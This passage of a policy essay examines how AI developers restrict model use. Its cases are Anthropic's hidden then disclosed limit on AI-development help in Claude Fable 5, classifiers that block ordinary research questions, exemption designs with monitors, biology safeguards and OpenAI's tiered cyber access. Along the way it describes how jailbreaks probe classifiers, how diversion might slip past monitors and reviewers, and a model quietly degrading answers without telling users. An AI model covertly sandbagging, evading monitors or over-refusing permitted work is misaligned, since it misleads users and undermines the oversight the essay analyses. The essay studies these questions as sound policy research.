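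The government's head start may also become more harmful. The review could delay outside groups by a month if developers would otherwise have shared a model with them at once. That delay matters little at present, but based on the figures in Nardo's table for February 2029, a group would lose about half of its research speed-up.

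## Claude Fable 5's limits on AI development work

Anthropic limited what the public could use Claude Fable 5 for three days before the Commerce Department restricted access to the model. One of Anthropic's limits covered building large language models, but much safety research also involves building or training them. The limit is the clearest case so far of a developer trying to keep a research agent from doing capabilities work.

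### What Anthropic restricted

Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for four subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of frontier (the most capable) language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 gives examples of this development work: pretraining pipelines (the systems that run a model's first and largest round of training), distributed training infrastructure (the software that spreads training over many chips) and the design of chips for machine learning.

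Anthropic worried that Fable 5 would speed up other developers, who might build equally dangerous models with weaker safeguards, though it said it was unsure how severe this risk was. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic wanted a technical limit that would also work on customers who ignored the terms.

An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered requests about hacking, biology or distillation, and the user saw a notice. The limit on AI development was originally secret, and the launch announcement listed the other three subjects but not this one. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), a forum post from the day after the release, reproduces the original system card paragraph, which Anthropic has since replaced. Fable 5 would still answer AI development requests, but less well. Anthropic weakened it by methods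 that included altering the user's prompt, adding a steering vector (numbers that push the model's internal activations in a chosen direction) and applying a small amount of extra training.

Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. The burden on those few customers could be heavy, depending on how much they use Claude. If all the affected traffic came from 0.1% of organisations, and they used Claude as much as the average customer, the limit would weaken the responses to about 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be 3%. The estimate doesn't show how many of these organisations were rivals and how many were universities or safety groups.

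### The reversal

Researchers found the paragraph within hours, and by the evening of 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the limit visible. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduced the company's explanation that a visible safeguard takes time to build because users can probe it, so it has to be robust. Anthropic said it could target an invisible one more narrowly, with few false positives, and release the model sooner.

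The explanation makes technical sense. UK AISI had published a method that finds jailbreaks by repeatedly changing a prompt and checking whether the classifier flags each version. A model that quietly does worse gives the attacker no such signal. One commenter on the forum post thought Chinese laboratories would learn to recognise the weakened answers within a few hours. Another doubted this, because a laboratory that had never seen the model's full ability would have nothing to compare the answers with.

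Honest researchers would also have had nothing to compare Fable 5's answers with. For example, a doctoral student might ask it to reproduce a published training method and get a worse result than the paper reports. The paper could be wrong, the code could contain a mistake, or Anthropic could have weakened the model. She couldn't tell which, so she wouldn't know to report that the limit had been wrongly applied to her work. According to the forum post, almost none of its author's friends in safety research could tell whether their projects would trigger the limit, which made them very hesitant to use Fable 5.

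The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic changed the disclosure but kept the restriction. Anthropic also warned that users might see more false positives, so the 0.03% estimate, which described the hidden version, may be too low for the visible one. The public had little time to check this before the June order took Fable 5 offline until July.

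### What happens to a blocked request

The limit still applied to Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says it covers "a narrow set" of tasks, which now include writing kernels (low-level programs that run on a chip) for certain non-standard chips. When a request hits the limit in Anthropic's own apps, the conversation switches to an Opus model, with a notice, and stays there unless the user switches back. People who use Claude through their own software get a refusal labelled "frontier_llm" and have to set up the switch themselves, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*.

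These details affect an agent more than a person typing questions. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so an agent might trigger the limit by opening a folder of training code. If the group has set up the switch, later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. A two-day experiment could run partly on Fable 5 and partly on Opus 4.8 without anyone planning it. Each response includes the name of the model that produced it, so a careful group would notice, but the group would then have to report a mixed result or start again. The group would also pay for the refused requests, because Anthropic charges for refusals in this category to deter people from probing the safeguards at scale.

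Still, a blocked researcher gets a very capable model, Opus 4.8, which powered the agents in the August study by Chen and colleagues. Safety researchers and rivals alike lose only the difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026), a product executive at Anthropic put the improvement over Opus 4.8 at 10 to 20 points. If the gap between restricted and unrestricted models grows, as Nardo expects, the limit will hinder safety research more.

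### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

A request to "make this training loop run twice as fast on 64 chips" could come from a rival laboratory or from a group trying to make models more honest. They differ in how they would use the faster loop, which can't be determined from the request. Asking for an explanation helps only a little, since anyone can claim to be doing alignment research.

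A classifier can recognise the subject of a request much more easily than its purpose. If a safety group sends 10,000 requests a month and 500 are about distributed training, a classifier that recognised this subject perfectly would flag all 500, even if none of them helped a rival. Anthropic reports that false positives are rarer in this category than in most others. But if Anthropic counts a flag as correct whenever the subject matches, none of those 500 requests would count as false positives.

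Anthropic's consumer terms do not separate the two any better. They prohibit developing competing services, "including to develop or train any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". Read literally, this could cover a student who trains a small model to detect lies.

The overlap is easiest to see in the engineering of three common safety projects.

| Project | Steps shared with capabilities work | What is specific to safety |
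|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against deception | Generate answers, score them, update the model, keep a run on many chips stable | The score rewards honesty |
| Interpretability tool | Run a large model efficiently, store its activations, write fast kernels, train a second model on the stored data | Researchers use the result to find out what the model represents |
| Test of AI research ability | Build a training task, write a strong reference solution, automate the scoring, run agents for days | Evaluators use the score to judge danger |

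In the deception project, the model answers questions that tempt it to lie, a grader scores its honesty, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. If someone replaces the questions with programming problems and the grader with software tests, the same code, mostly unchanged, will train the model to program better.

An interpretability tool helps researchers work out what a model's internal activations mean. A common type is a second, smaller network that learns to break the activations into separate features. It needs an enormous number of activations to learn from, so the team first has to run the large model quickly and cheaply. Every company that sells access to a model wants to do the same. The research firm SemiAnalysis complained that Fable 5 was degrading its work on this problem, according to The Next Web. Running a model efficiently is mostly routine engineering,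 and a safety team could probably use Opus 4.8 for it with only a modest delay.

Testing AI research ability is the hardest case, because an evaluator must ask Fable 5 to speed up pretraining to learn whether it can. If the limit redirects the request to Opus 4.8, the evaluator measures the wrong model. In the discussion under *Model access for third-parties*, someone from METR wrote that working only with Fable 5's safeguards on would be "pretty bad for our ability to measure AI R&D". A finished test is also useful for capabilities work, because a developer can train a model to score well on it. No filter on requests can permit the test while blocking the task, so evaluators need an exemption.

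### Diversion and spillover

Deliberate diversion happens when someone obtains an agent for safety research and uses it for something else, such as improving a rival's model. That person is lying, and the lie may leave evidence that vetting and logs can reveal, such as unfamiliar code, the wrong benchmarks or a second employer.

Safety results can also make AI more capable, even when everyone involved is honest. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them motivated by safety, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of which of two behaviours is better. OpenAI later used this technique to make ChatGPT. Fixing some of the failures in the August study could have a similar effect, since customers would pay for a model that hallucinates less.

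Identity checks and logs can't prevent spillover, because nobody has broken a rule. Researchers and funders have to decide whether the safety gain is worth the spillover, and for work on hallucination it very likely is. A filter on requests is badly suited to that decision because it acts before the work is done, and people often recognise spillover only when they see the result.

### What researchers said was blocked

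An employee of Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how the arrival of advanced AI might go, reported frequent blocks while using Fable 5 for about five days to review documents and think through strategy. Another participant in the same discussion was blocked after asking about a Forethought article's claim that the human brain is undertrained. A reader commenting on Lambert's *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers* complained that Fable 5 had flagged a question about why few people had followed up a 2012 paper on reinforcement learning.

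A commenter on the silent-safeguards post was checking some doubtful mathematics in a machine-learning preprint when Opus 4.8 took over. The commenter thought the work was still high quality and would not have noticed the switch without being notified.

These are a handful of anecdotes, mostly from the model's first weeks. Users often couldn't tell which classifier had acted, and some suspected the biology filter. The anecdotes are weak evidence that the limit stopped any serious safety project, but they suggest that Fable 5's filters caught ordinary reading and discussion, which would hardly help anyone build a pretraining pipeline.

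### Who had a version without the limits

METR tested Mythos 5's ability to do AI research before the release. Its findings were consistent with Anthropic's own conclusion that the model remained well below the company's human engineers. Anthropic gives some outside evaluators versions without safety training, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that Mythos 5 lacks Fable 5's classifiers altogether. (Google, which builds competing models, belongs to Project Glasswing. If it was among the partners that received Mythos 5, only its contract and Anthropic's monitoring would have discouraged it from using the model for AI development.)

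Evaluators' access after the launch is less clear. In July, a participant in the forum discussion said that Apollo Research did not have access to Fable 5 without the strict classifiers for AI research. The participant from METR would not describe METR's access beyond what its published evaluations had disclosed. Others objected to this silence, but one thought it wise, arguing that publicity would bring developers many similar requests and make special access more burdensome to give.

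METR gained more access in October. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, except to the model's architecture. Anthropic was also developing two lower tiers of access for other evaluators. METR's access should make it much easier to test AI research ability. But Anthropic granted it so that METR could assess the company, and it doesn't help a nonprofit that wants Fable 5 to help build an interpretability tool.

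Lambert, who works on open models, had proposed that Anthropic verify researchers, including academics and staff at nonprofits like that one, and then give them the model without the safeguards. Anthropic already does this through verification programmes for life scientists and for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes the life science programme as giving approved organisations its most capable models for internal research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 names only these two programmes, and the help page for Fable mentions possible further access only for biology and cyberdefence.

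By September 2026, Anthropic had published a way for virus researchers to seek an exemption, but had not done so for researchers who study deception in language models. Deception researchers could report a mistaken flag or file an appeal, according to *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*. Anthropic uses those reports to adjust the classifiers and does not promise the researchers an exemption.

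A researcher blocked by Fable 5's filters could try a competitor's model, though this is only a partial solution. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those on any other frontier model. OpenAI has also made exceptions for individual outsiders, as it did for METR with GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants in the forum discussion said that OpenAI gave the untuned version of GPT-4 to outside researchers quite freely around 2023. They remembered developers being far less willing to share models tuned to be helpful but never trained to refuse, which are more useful and more dangerous. None of them described a standing programme at any developer that lifts limits on AI research for people who qualify.

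### Safety or a commercial lead

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the secret limit strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs". Will Brown of the AI company Prime Intellect told Wired that Anthropic seemed to trust nobody else to do AI research. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which had just filed confidentially for a stock-market listing at a valuation of $965 billion.

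Anthropic's developer documentation gives the critics some support. It describes the cyber and biology categories by the harm a request could do, but describes "frontier_llm" as help with competing models, which its commercial terms restrict. The company's own staff can use the same abilities to build the next Claude. Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI, which makes it harder to see how Fable 5 would dangerously accelerate anyone else. (A smaller speed-up can still matter, though, and a laboratory that is far behind may learn more from the leading model than its maker does.)

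But Anthropic had described the risk in a February report, months before it had this product to protect. According to the Center for AI Safety, Anthropic argued the week before the release that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development, though Anthropic would not pause alone. The limit probably does obstruct some of the developers it was aimed at. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, thought Chinese companies might find it nearly impossible to use Fable 5 to speed up development of their own models. Like any blocked user, they could still try to use Opus 4.8.

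Both motives may be real. A rule that exempts the leading laboratory can't slow the frontier directly, so its safety value depends on the leader being more careful than the companies the rule holds back. Anthropic believes it is more careful, but outsiders have little reason to take its word for it. An exemption for safety groups would be a useful sign of good faith. A group that trains only small models is no commercial threat to Anthropic, so exempting it would mainly require staff to vet it, which Anthropic already provides for life scientists.

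In a post quoted by Fortune (2026), Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the nonprofit research group Fast.ai, proposed the reverse of Anthropic's rule: the laboratory with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI work, while everyone else gets access. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stop advancing. But the second-best laboratory could advance it by using the leader's model to overtake the leader. Howard's rule would spread power more evenly, but outsiders would struggle to check whether the leader was keeping its promise.

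### Approving projects instead of filtering requests

Lambert's proposal would grant exemptions based on who the researcher is. That would exclude people who openly work for rival companies, but it would be harder to apply to a professor who advises a start-up or a postdoc who later joins one. A developer could reduce this problem by tying the exemption to a project. The research group would describe the models it plans to train, their size, the benchmarks and the expected computing power. The developer would lift the "frontier_llm" limit for the named accounts until the project ended.

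Project approval gives reviewers a stated plan to compare with later behaviour. But research changes direction, and if every change needs a new application, researchers will either wait or write applications so vague that they permit anything. Groups also have to show the developer their unpublished ideas, which is awkward if their work criticises that developer. An independent panel could read the applications instead.

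Logs of computing power would separate small safety projects from frontier training very clearly. A standard estimate of the arithmetic needed to train a model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Training a model of 8 billion parameters on 1 billion tokens takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵, which is about 200,000 times as much. A developer could allow the group a thousand times what it needs and still be sure that it wasn't training a frontier model.

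But finding new ideas takes much less computing power than training frontier models. The agents in the August study used at most 240 chip-hours on each failure. A similar experiment to find better pretraining methods would fit easily under the cap, and a rival with its own chips could then scale up the best one. The developer would also depend on cloud companies for the logs, because most groups rent their chips from them.

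Reviewing what the agent produces could catch this, at a price. At 15 minutes each, a person would need 400 hours, or ten working weeks, to read all 1,601 methods from the August study. Reading a random 5% would take 20 hours. If a dishonest member had slipped in *k* methods for another purpose, the reviewer would see at least one with probability

1 − 0.95^*k*,

which is 40% for 10 methods and 92% for 50. This assumes that the reviewer recognises the diverted work on sight. An automatic monitor like the one Chen and colleagues used could read everything, and it would be well suited to simple questions such as whether the agent trained the approved model on the approved benchmark. It would be much less use for judging whether an honest result helps capabilities more than safety.

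A reasonable exemption would combine project approval with a generous cap on computing power, an automatic monitor and occasional human checks. This would add perhaps a few days of paperwork for a group that trains small models and already publishes its code. A determined member could still remember a good idea and take it to a new employer, as employees of AI companies can. The developer would have to waive some of these conditions for evaluators, because a test of AI research ability looks like diversion to any monitor that lacks information about the test.

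## Biology work: weapons risk and vetted access

A researcher who uses an agent to develop a biological weapon could help kill a great many people, while one who secretly uses it to help a rival company may reduce the developer's lead. Anthropic therefore blocks far more in biology than in AI development, though vetted biologists can get an exemption.

### Misuse through an approved account

A member of a research group could start using its agent for biological weapons work, or an outsider could do so through a member's account. Anthropic's September report on misuse describes criminals who stole a company's AI access keys from its software suppliers and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Those criminals wanted money, but someone could use a stolen key just as well for biological work.

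The same report contains five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. The scientists evaded Anthropic's regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their work, and the company banned the accounts. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, their countries and the organisms involved, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. One scientist had asked Claude to help with a grant application for virus research, and that research may have been legitimate.

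The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) noted some scepticism about Anthropic's claims, and outsiders can't check the cases because they don't include names. Nobody has shown that any of these scientists wanted a weapon, or that Claude gave them much help. The cases are better evidence of how people hide their identities. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to military institutions. Such a platform can look like a single customer to a developer, and so can a safety group whose members all send jobs through one account, though on a smaller scale.

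The safety group is easier to monitor than a group of virologists in one respect. It trains small models to be honest, so questions about viruses, which are normal among virologists, would be odd enough there to justify a phone call. Someone could split a weapons project into harmless-looking pieces, and some, such as the statistics, wouldn't look like biology, but many would. The person would also need a laboratory, which few AI safety groups have.

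### A trial with 153 beginners

The best public evidence on how much models help beginners in the laboratory comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

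For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks. Together, the tasks modeled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus that isn't known to cause disease. The staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

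This result can easily be over-read because so few people finished. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, more than doubling it, or anything in between. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%.

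The secondary results slightly favour the models. In the cell culture task, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. A larger share of the AI group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main measure.

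The models often gave wrong answers on the task that required choosing DNA fragments, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. People who used AI more did no better at cell culture than those who used it less.

### Why skilled teams are different

Much of what stopped the beginners would not stop a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills, can recognise a wrong answer and knows what to ask next. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their result differs from reports that AI speeds up trained researchers. They also warn against treating the trial as an estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with models connected to further tools.

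A research agent is such a system. It can work for two days without anyone typing, whereas the trial's participants sent chatbots an average of 23 prompts a day. The models have also changed since the trial. The newest ones it included were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which arrived in its last two weeks.

But skill could also make a model less useful, since an expert already knows much of the information it would provide. The gain may be largest at the edge of the expert's field, where the team would otherwise have to recruit another specialist. Measuring the gain would require a study of skilled teams, and the results might be unsafe to publish in full.

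Laboratory work may become less of an obstacle. Anthropic has built a laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area and wants Claude to direct robots that carry out experiments there, according to people who spoke to Reuters for an article in The Korea Times. The company's head of life sciences said such automation was in its "very early innings".

### CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic uses two thresholds to judge how much a model could help with chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

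In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities and judged that it fell short of CB-2, though this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. In the Mythos 5.1 system card, Anthropic reaches the same conclusions on both thresholds and again describes the judgement as uncertain.

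None of this contradicts the trial, because CB-1 concerns someone with more training than most of the participants had, and these models are about a year newer. But a verdict on CB-1 or CB-2 is a company's judgement about its own product, whereas the trial measured what people achieved in a laboratory.

Few outsiders have been able to check that judgement. The forum post *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic gave outside reviewers a near-final version of the model to assess other risks but disclosed no outside assessment of CB risk. It also recommends testing the model with more computing time, or at least showing how its scores change as computing time increases. Those results would be useful before giving agents to outside groups, since a well-funded group could run them for much longer than a company's tests do.

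Another post, *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, points out that Anthropic added safeguards even though Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2. It proposes warning levels between the thresholds, based on which obstacles to a weapon a model removes. These levels would suit access decisions because recipients face different obstacles. A model that replaces a specialist's advice adds more danger at a company with a virology laboratory than at a nonprofit without one.

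### What Fable 5 still blocks

Fable 5 launched in June with almost all biology blocked. Anthropic chose a broad filter so it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a narrower one. It presented the narrower filter on 7 August in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

The company had rewritten the rules for which topics the classifier should catch, asked experts about the changes and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, this cut switches to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 can now help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and it gives doctors more help with clinical work.

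Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Claude Opus 5, so Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development. Such work is dual-use. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic says the new filter still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use requests, but it gives no figure for those it misses, so outsiders can't tell how much security Anthropic gave up for the 85%.

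Anthropic treats Opus 5, too, as having CB-1 capabilities. The switch therefore reduces the help a malicious user could get but does not eliminate it, and Opus 5's own safeguards have to limit what remains.

Later scores suggest that those safeguards matter more as the weaker models improve. On a protein design test listed in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the newer Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off, against 85.1% for Mythos 5.2 and 79.1% for Mythos 5.1. So on this test, a model on general sale would have beaten a restricted one if nobody had limited it. (Protein design is useful mainstream science, and the score says nothing directly about weapons.)

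### Programmes for vetted biologists

Anthropic promised in August to give biologists a way to access its most capable models. Later that month, it said in *Expanding support for scientists* that it was setting up a programme with the US government and had begun enrolling participants. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now gives vetted users Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that permit more biology work.

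OpenAI has several routes to vetted access for biology work. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes the basic route, which covers the company's mainline models. *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* sets out stricter entry rules for GPT-Rosalind, a separate model for life scientists. *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes a scheme for less restricted services, and *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announces one for people who build defences against biological threats.

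| Programme | What it provides | Who can get it | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Life Sciences Verification | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards | Vetted life scientists | Anthropic keeps Mythos data for 30 days by default |
| OpenAI, Trusted Access for Biology | Mainline models | Vetted organisations | Details of the organisation and its planned uses |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind | Its most capable model for life science | Business customers, and US university laboratories under a separate plan | Approved users only, plus safety and compliance rules |
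| OpenAI, Special Access | A less restricted version of its services | Select institutions with service agreements | Review of biosafety and security controls, among other things |
| OpenAI, Rosalind Biodefense | Advanced capabilities for defence | Vetted developers and government partners | Work on biodefence |

Most of these conditions concern organisations. OpenAI's *Request access* for GPT-Rosalind asks whether an organisation does legitimate scientific research. When Anthropic exempted some users from its classifiers in 2025, it considered whether the organisation was legitimate, followed Anthropic's policies and had good information security. Such checks keep out front companies and careless laboratories, but not a trusted employee who later decides to misuse the model.

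Keeping data for 30 days lets Anthropic examine recent requests when it becomes suspicious. But if someone spread a project over six months, the early requests would be deleted before the later ones looked alarming, unless Anthropic had already flagged them and kept them longer.

Anthropic also screens the projects of researchers who ask for free credits under its AI for Science programme. They must pass a biosecurity assessment, which looks for work that could speed up harmful applications. The proposals are short, so this review places little burden on honest applicants.

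An AI safety group may not fit any of these programmes well. Testing whether a model refuses dangerous questions isn't life science research, and a reviewer who expects applications from drug companies might not know how to assess one from a safety group.

### The Select Agent Program and the anthrax letters

The United States screens both the institutions and the individuals that work with dangerous organisms. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, a laboratory must register before it can hold certain pathogens and toxins, and everyone with access to them needs approval. The FBI checks each person against criminal, immigration and other records. Grounds for refusal include a serious conviction, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces and suspected links to terrorism. Approval lasts at most three years. For the most dangerous agents, the laboratory must also assess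 each person's suitability before they get access and keep assessing it afterwards.

A private company can't search most of these records, so an AI developer would need the government's help to copy the system. The program already gives some protection, because a person with an AI agent would still need approval to obtain a listed organism legally in the United States. But it doesn't control advice, and a new weapon of the kind CB-2 concerns might not be on the list.

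The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and sickened 17 others, may show the limits of any such check. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. He had a security clearance, handled anthrax as part of his job, and helped investigators examine the evidence. He died in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the case.

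The scientific evidence was weaker than the FBI had suggested. Investigators had linked the spores genetically to a flask in Ivins's care, but many other people also had access to it. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council found the evidence consistent with that link but said that science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

Congress introduced the FBI checks after the attacks, so they could not have stopped the letters. But Ivins kept his access for years after the checks took effect. Either they failed to flag a guilty man, or he was innocent and investigators may never have found the sender, who could have been another insider.

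A hosted agent would leave better evidence of how it was used than laboratory glassware does. With separate accounts, the developer's logs would record what each account requested, but not who was using it or what happened in a laboratory afterwards.

### Whether a safety group needs biology

Most AI safety groups could work without advanced biology. Chen and colleagues' agents worked on ten failures, such as sycophancy and deception, and none of them requires a model that understands virology. An interpretability team needs good engineering, and a team that studies reward hacking can use programming tasks.

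For these groups, filtering by subject therefore works much better in biology than in AI development. A developer could leave the public model's biology filter on for every outside group and lift it only for named people with a reason.

Judging by Anthropic's own scores, Fable 5.2's safeguards would usually reduce performance only slightly. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model, and their scores differ because of tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. On a test of scientific research by agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. The loss could be larger on other work, particularly if a filter catches innocent questions about brains or evolution.

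If a group's agent has the same filter and the same underlying ability as the model on general sale, a spy in the group gets no more help with biology than any customer could buy. The developer could then give the group generous use of the agent for its own research without adding much to the risk of a biological weapon.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outside researchers need the filter lifted. If 0.2% of researchers are compromised, as in the earlier screening example, lifting it only for those 50 reduces the chance that at least one compromised person gets advanced biology from 86% to about 10%, and everyone keeps access to the agent itself. The true chance would be higher than 10%, because someone who wants a weapon is more likely than others to apply for the exemption. Even so, reviewers could spend their time on 50 applications instead of 1,000.

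A filter outside the model is enough when the developer runs the model. It gives no protection if a group receives the weights, and a group studying the model in depth may need the filter off. In either case, the developer would have to remove dangerous knowledge from the model itself. One method, gradient routing, confines what a model learns about a subject to one part of the network, which the developer can later switch off. Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose the knowledge, but further training can often bring it back.

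*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes a different use for both ideas: recognising which category a request belongs to, so that a system could answer verified users and refuse everyone else. Developers usually use a smaller model as the monitor, which may not understand what the larger model has written. The proposal is meant to avoid that weakness, but it is theoretical, and its title overstates what has been demonstrated.

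Removing biology capabilities by default would badly hurt a few groups. Evaluators who test whether a model has reached CB-2 need its full biology capabilities, as do people who build biological safeguards and test what gets past them. Researchers who study unlearning need a model that still has the knowledge they are trying to remove, though a small open-weight model may often be enough. Ordinary safety groups would notice the limit occasionally, for example when an agent runs a general science test that includes advanced biology questions.

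The evaluators' exemption matters most, because outsiders should check Anthropic's uncertain judgement about CB-2. A developer could give two or three named evaluators a separate agent for the biology tests, with its own logs and an end date, and leave the filter on for their colleagues. The evaluators would have to keep detailed results out of the group's shared files. They might also be unable to publish the most alarming results, so the public would have to rely on their summary without being able to check it.

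## OpenAI's identity checks and access tiers for cyber work

Security specialists also need exemptions from a model's filters, and OpenAI has built its most detailed vetting programme for them. It has published most of the procedure, so a developer vetting safety groups for access to research agents could copy the useful parts.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

The programme began with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model that OpenAI treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Classifiers sent suspicious requests to an older model, GPT-5.2, according to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*. They were bound to flag some legitimate work, because someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in a program may want to fix them or exploit them. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), OpenAI said that people who verified their identity would meet fewer blocks, and that researchers who needed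 a more permissive model could ask for an invitation.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI starts Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot |
| 14 April | OpenAI adds tiers and offers GPT-5.4-Cyber to the highest ones |
| 7 May | OpenAI sets three levels of access to GPT-5.5 |
| 10 August | OpenAI introduces two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| 1 October | Existing individual users must have a hardware security key |

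OpenAI has used the name Daybreak since May, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), and Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of that program.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the three access levels OpenAI offered in May, using a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. When a user asked for a working exploit, standard GPT-5.5 refused and offered a scanner instead. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to help attack a live address. GPT-5.5-Cyber built the live attack and used it to break into a test service. OpenAI intended the middle level for most defensive work, such as analysing malware and checking patches, and the top level for authorised attacks on a client's or employer's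 systems. Even with trusted access, the safeguards blocked credential theft and the deployment of malware.

GPT-5.5-Cyber was not meant to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5. OpenAI had mainly trained it to refuse less.

### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

By the end of November, OpenAI offered the following access.

| | Standard | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended work | Secure coding, code review, patching | Malware analysis, incident response, vulnerability triage | Penetration testing, exploit development, controlled research |
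| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and older general models | Normal refusals | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models | Normal refusals | Normal refusals, with some exceptions | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No | No | Yes |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No | No | With separate approval |
| Who can apply | No application needed | Individuals, companies, governments | Businesses only |

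The exceptions in the third row are for Blue users whose organisation also has Red approval.

Blue and Red differ greatly in how they handle advanced requests, such as chaining several exploits or bypassing a login. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of these requests. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6-Cyber 95.0%. Blue switches off the filters around the model, but OpenAI has also trained GPT-5.6 Sol to refuse such requests. The test is weak evidence of how much Blue helps with ordinary defence, since it includes only the requests most likely to be refused.

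A developer that lifted a filter for a safety group could run into the same problem, because a model that has learned to refuse a request will still refuse it without the filter. The developer may need to train a separate version, which may be worse in other ways. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes partly to its shorter reports.

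Individuals, unlike companies, can't apply for Red, so an independent researcher has to choose between OpenAI's newest models and fewer refusals. Nardo expects a similar but larger access gap in AI research. It is unclear from OpenAI's published rules whether a nonprofit or a university counts as a business for Red.

### An applicant's progress

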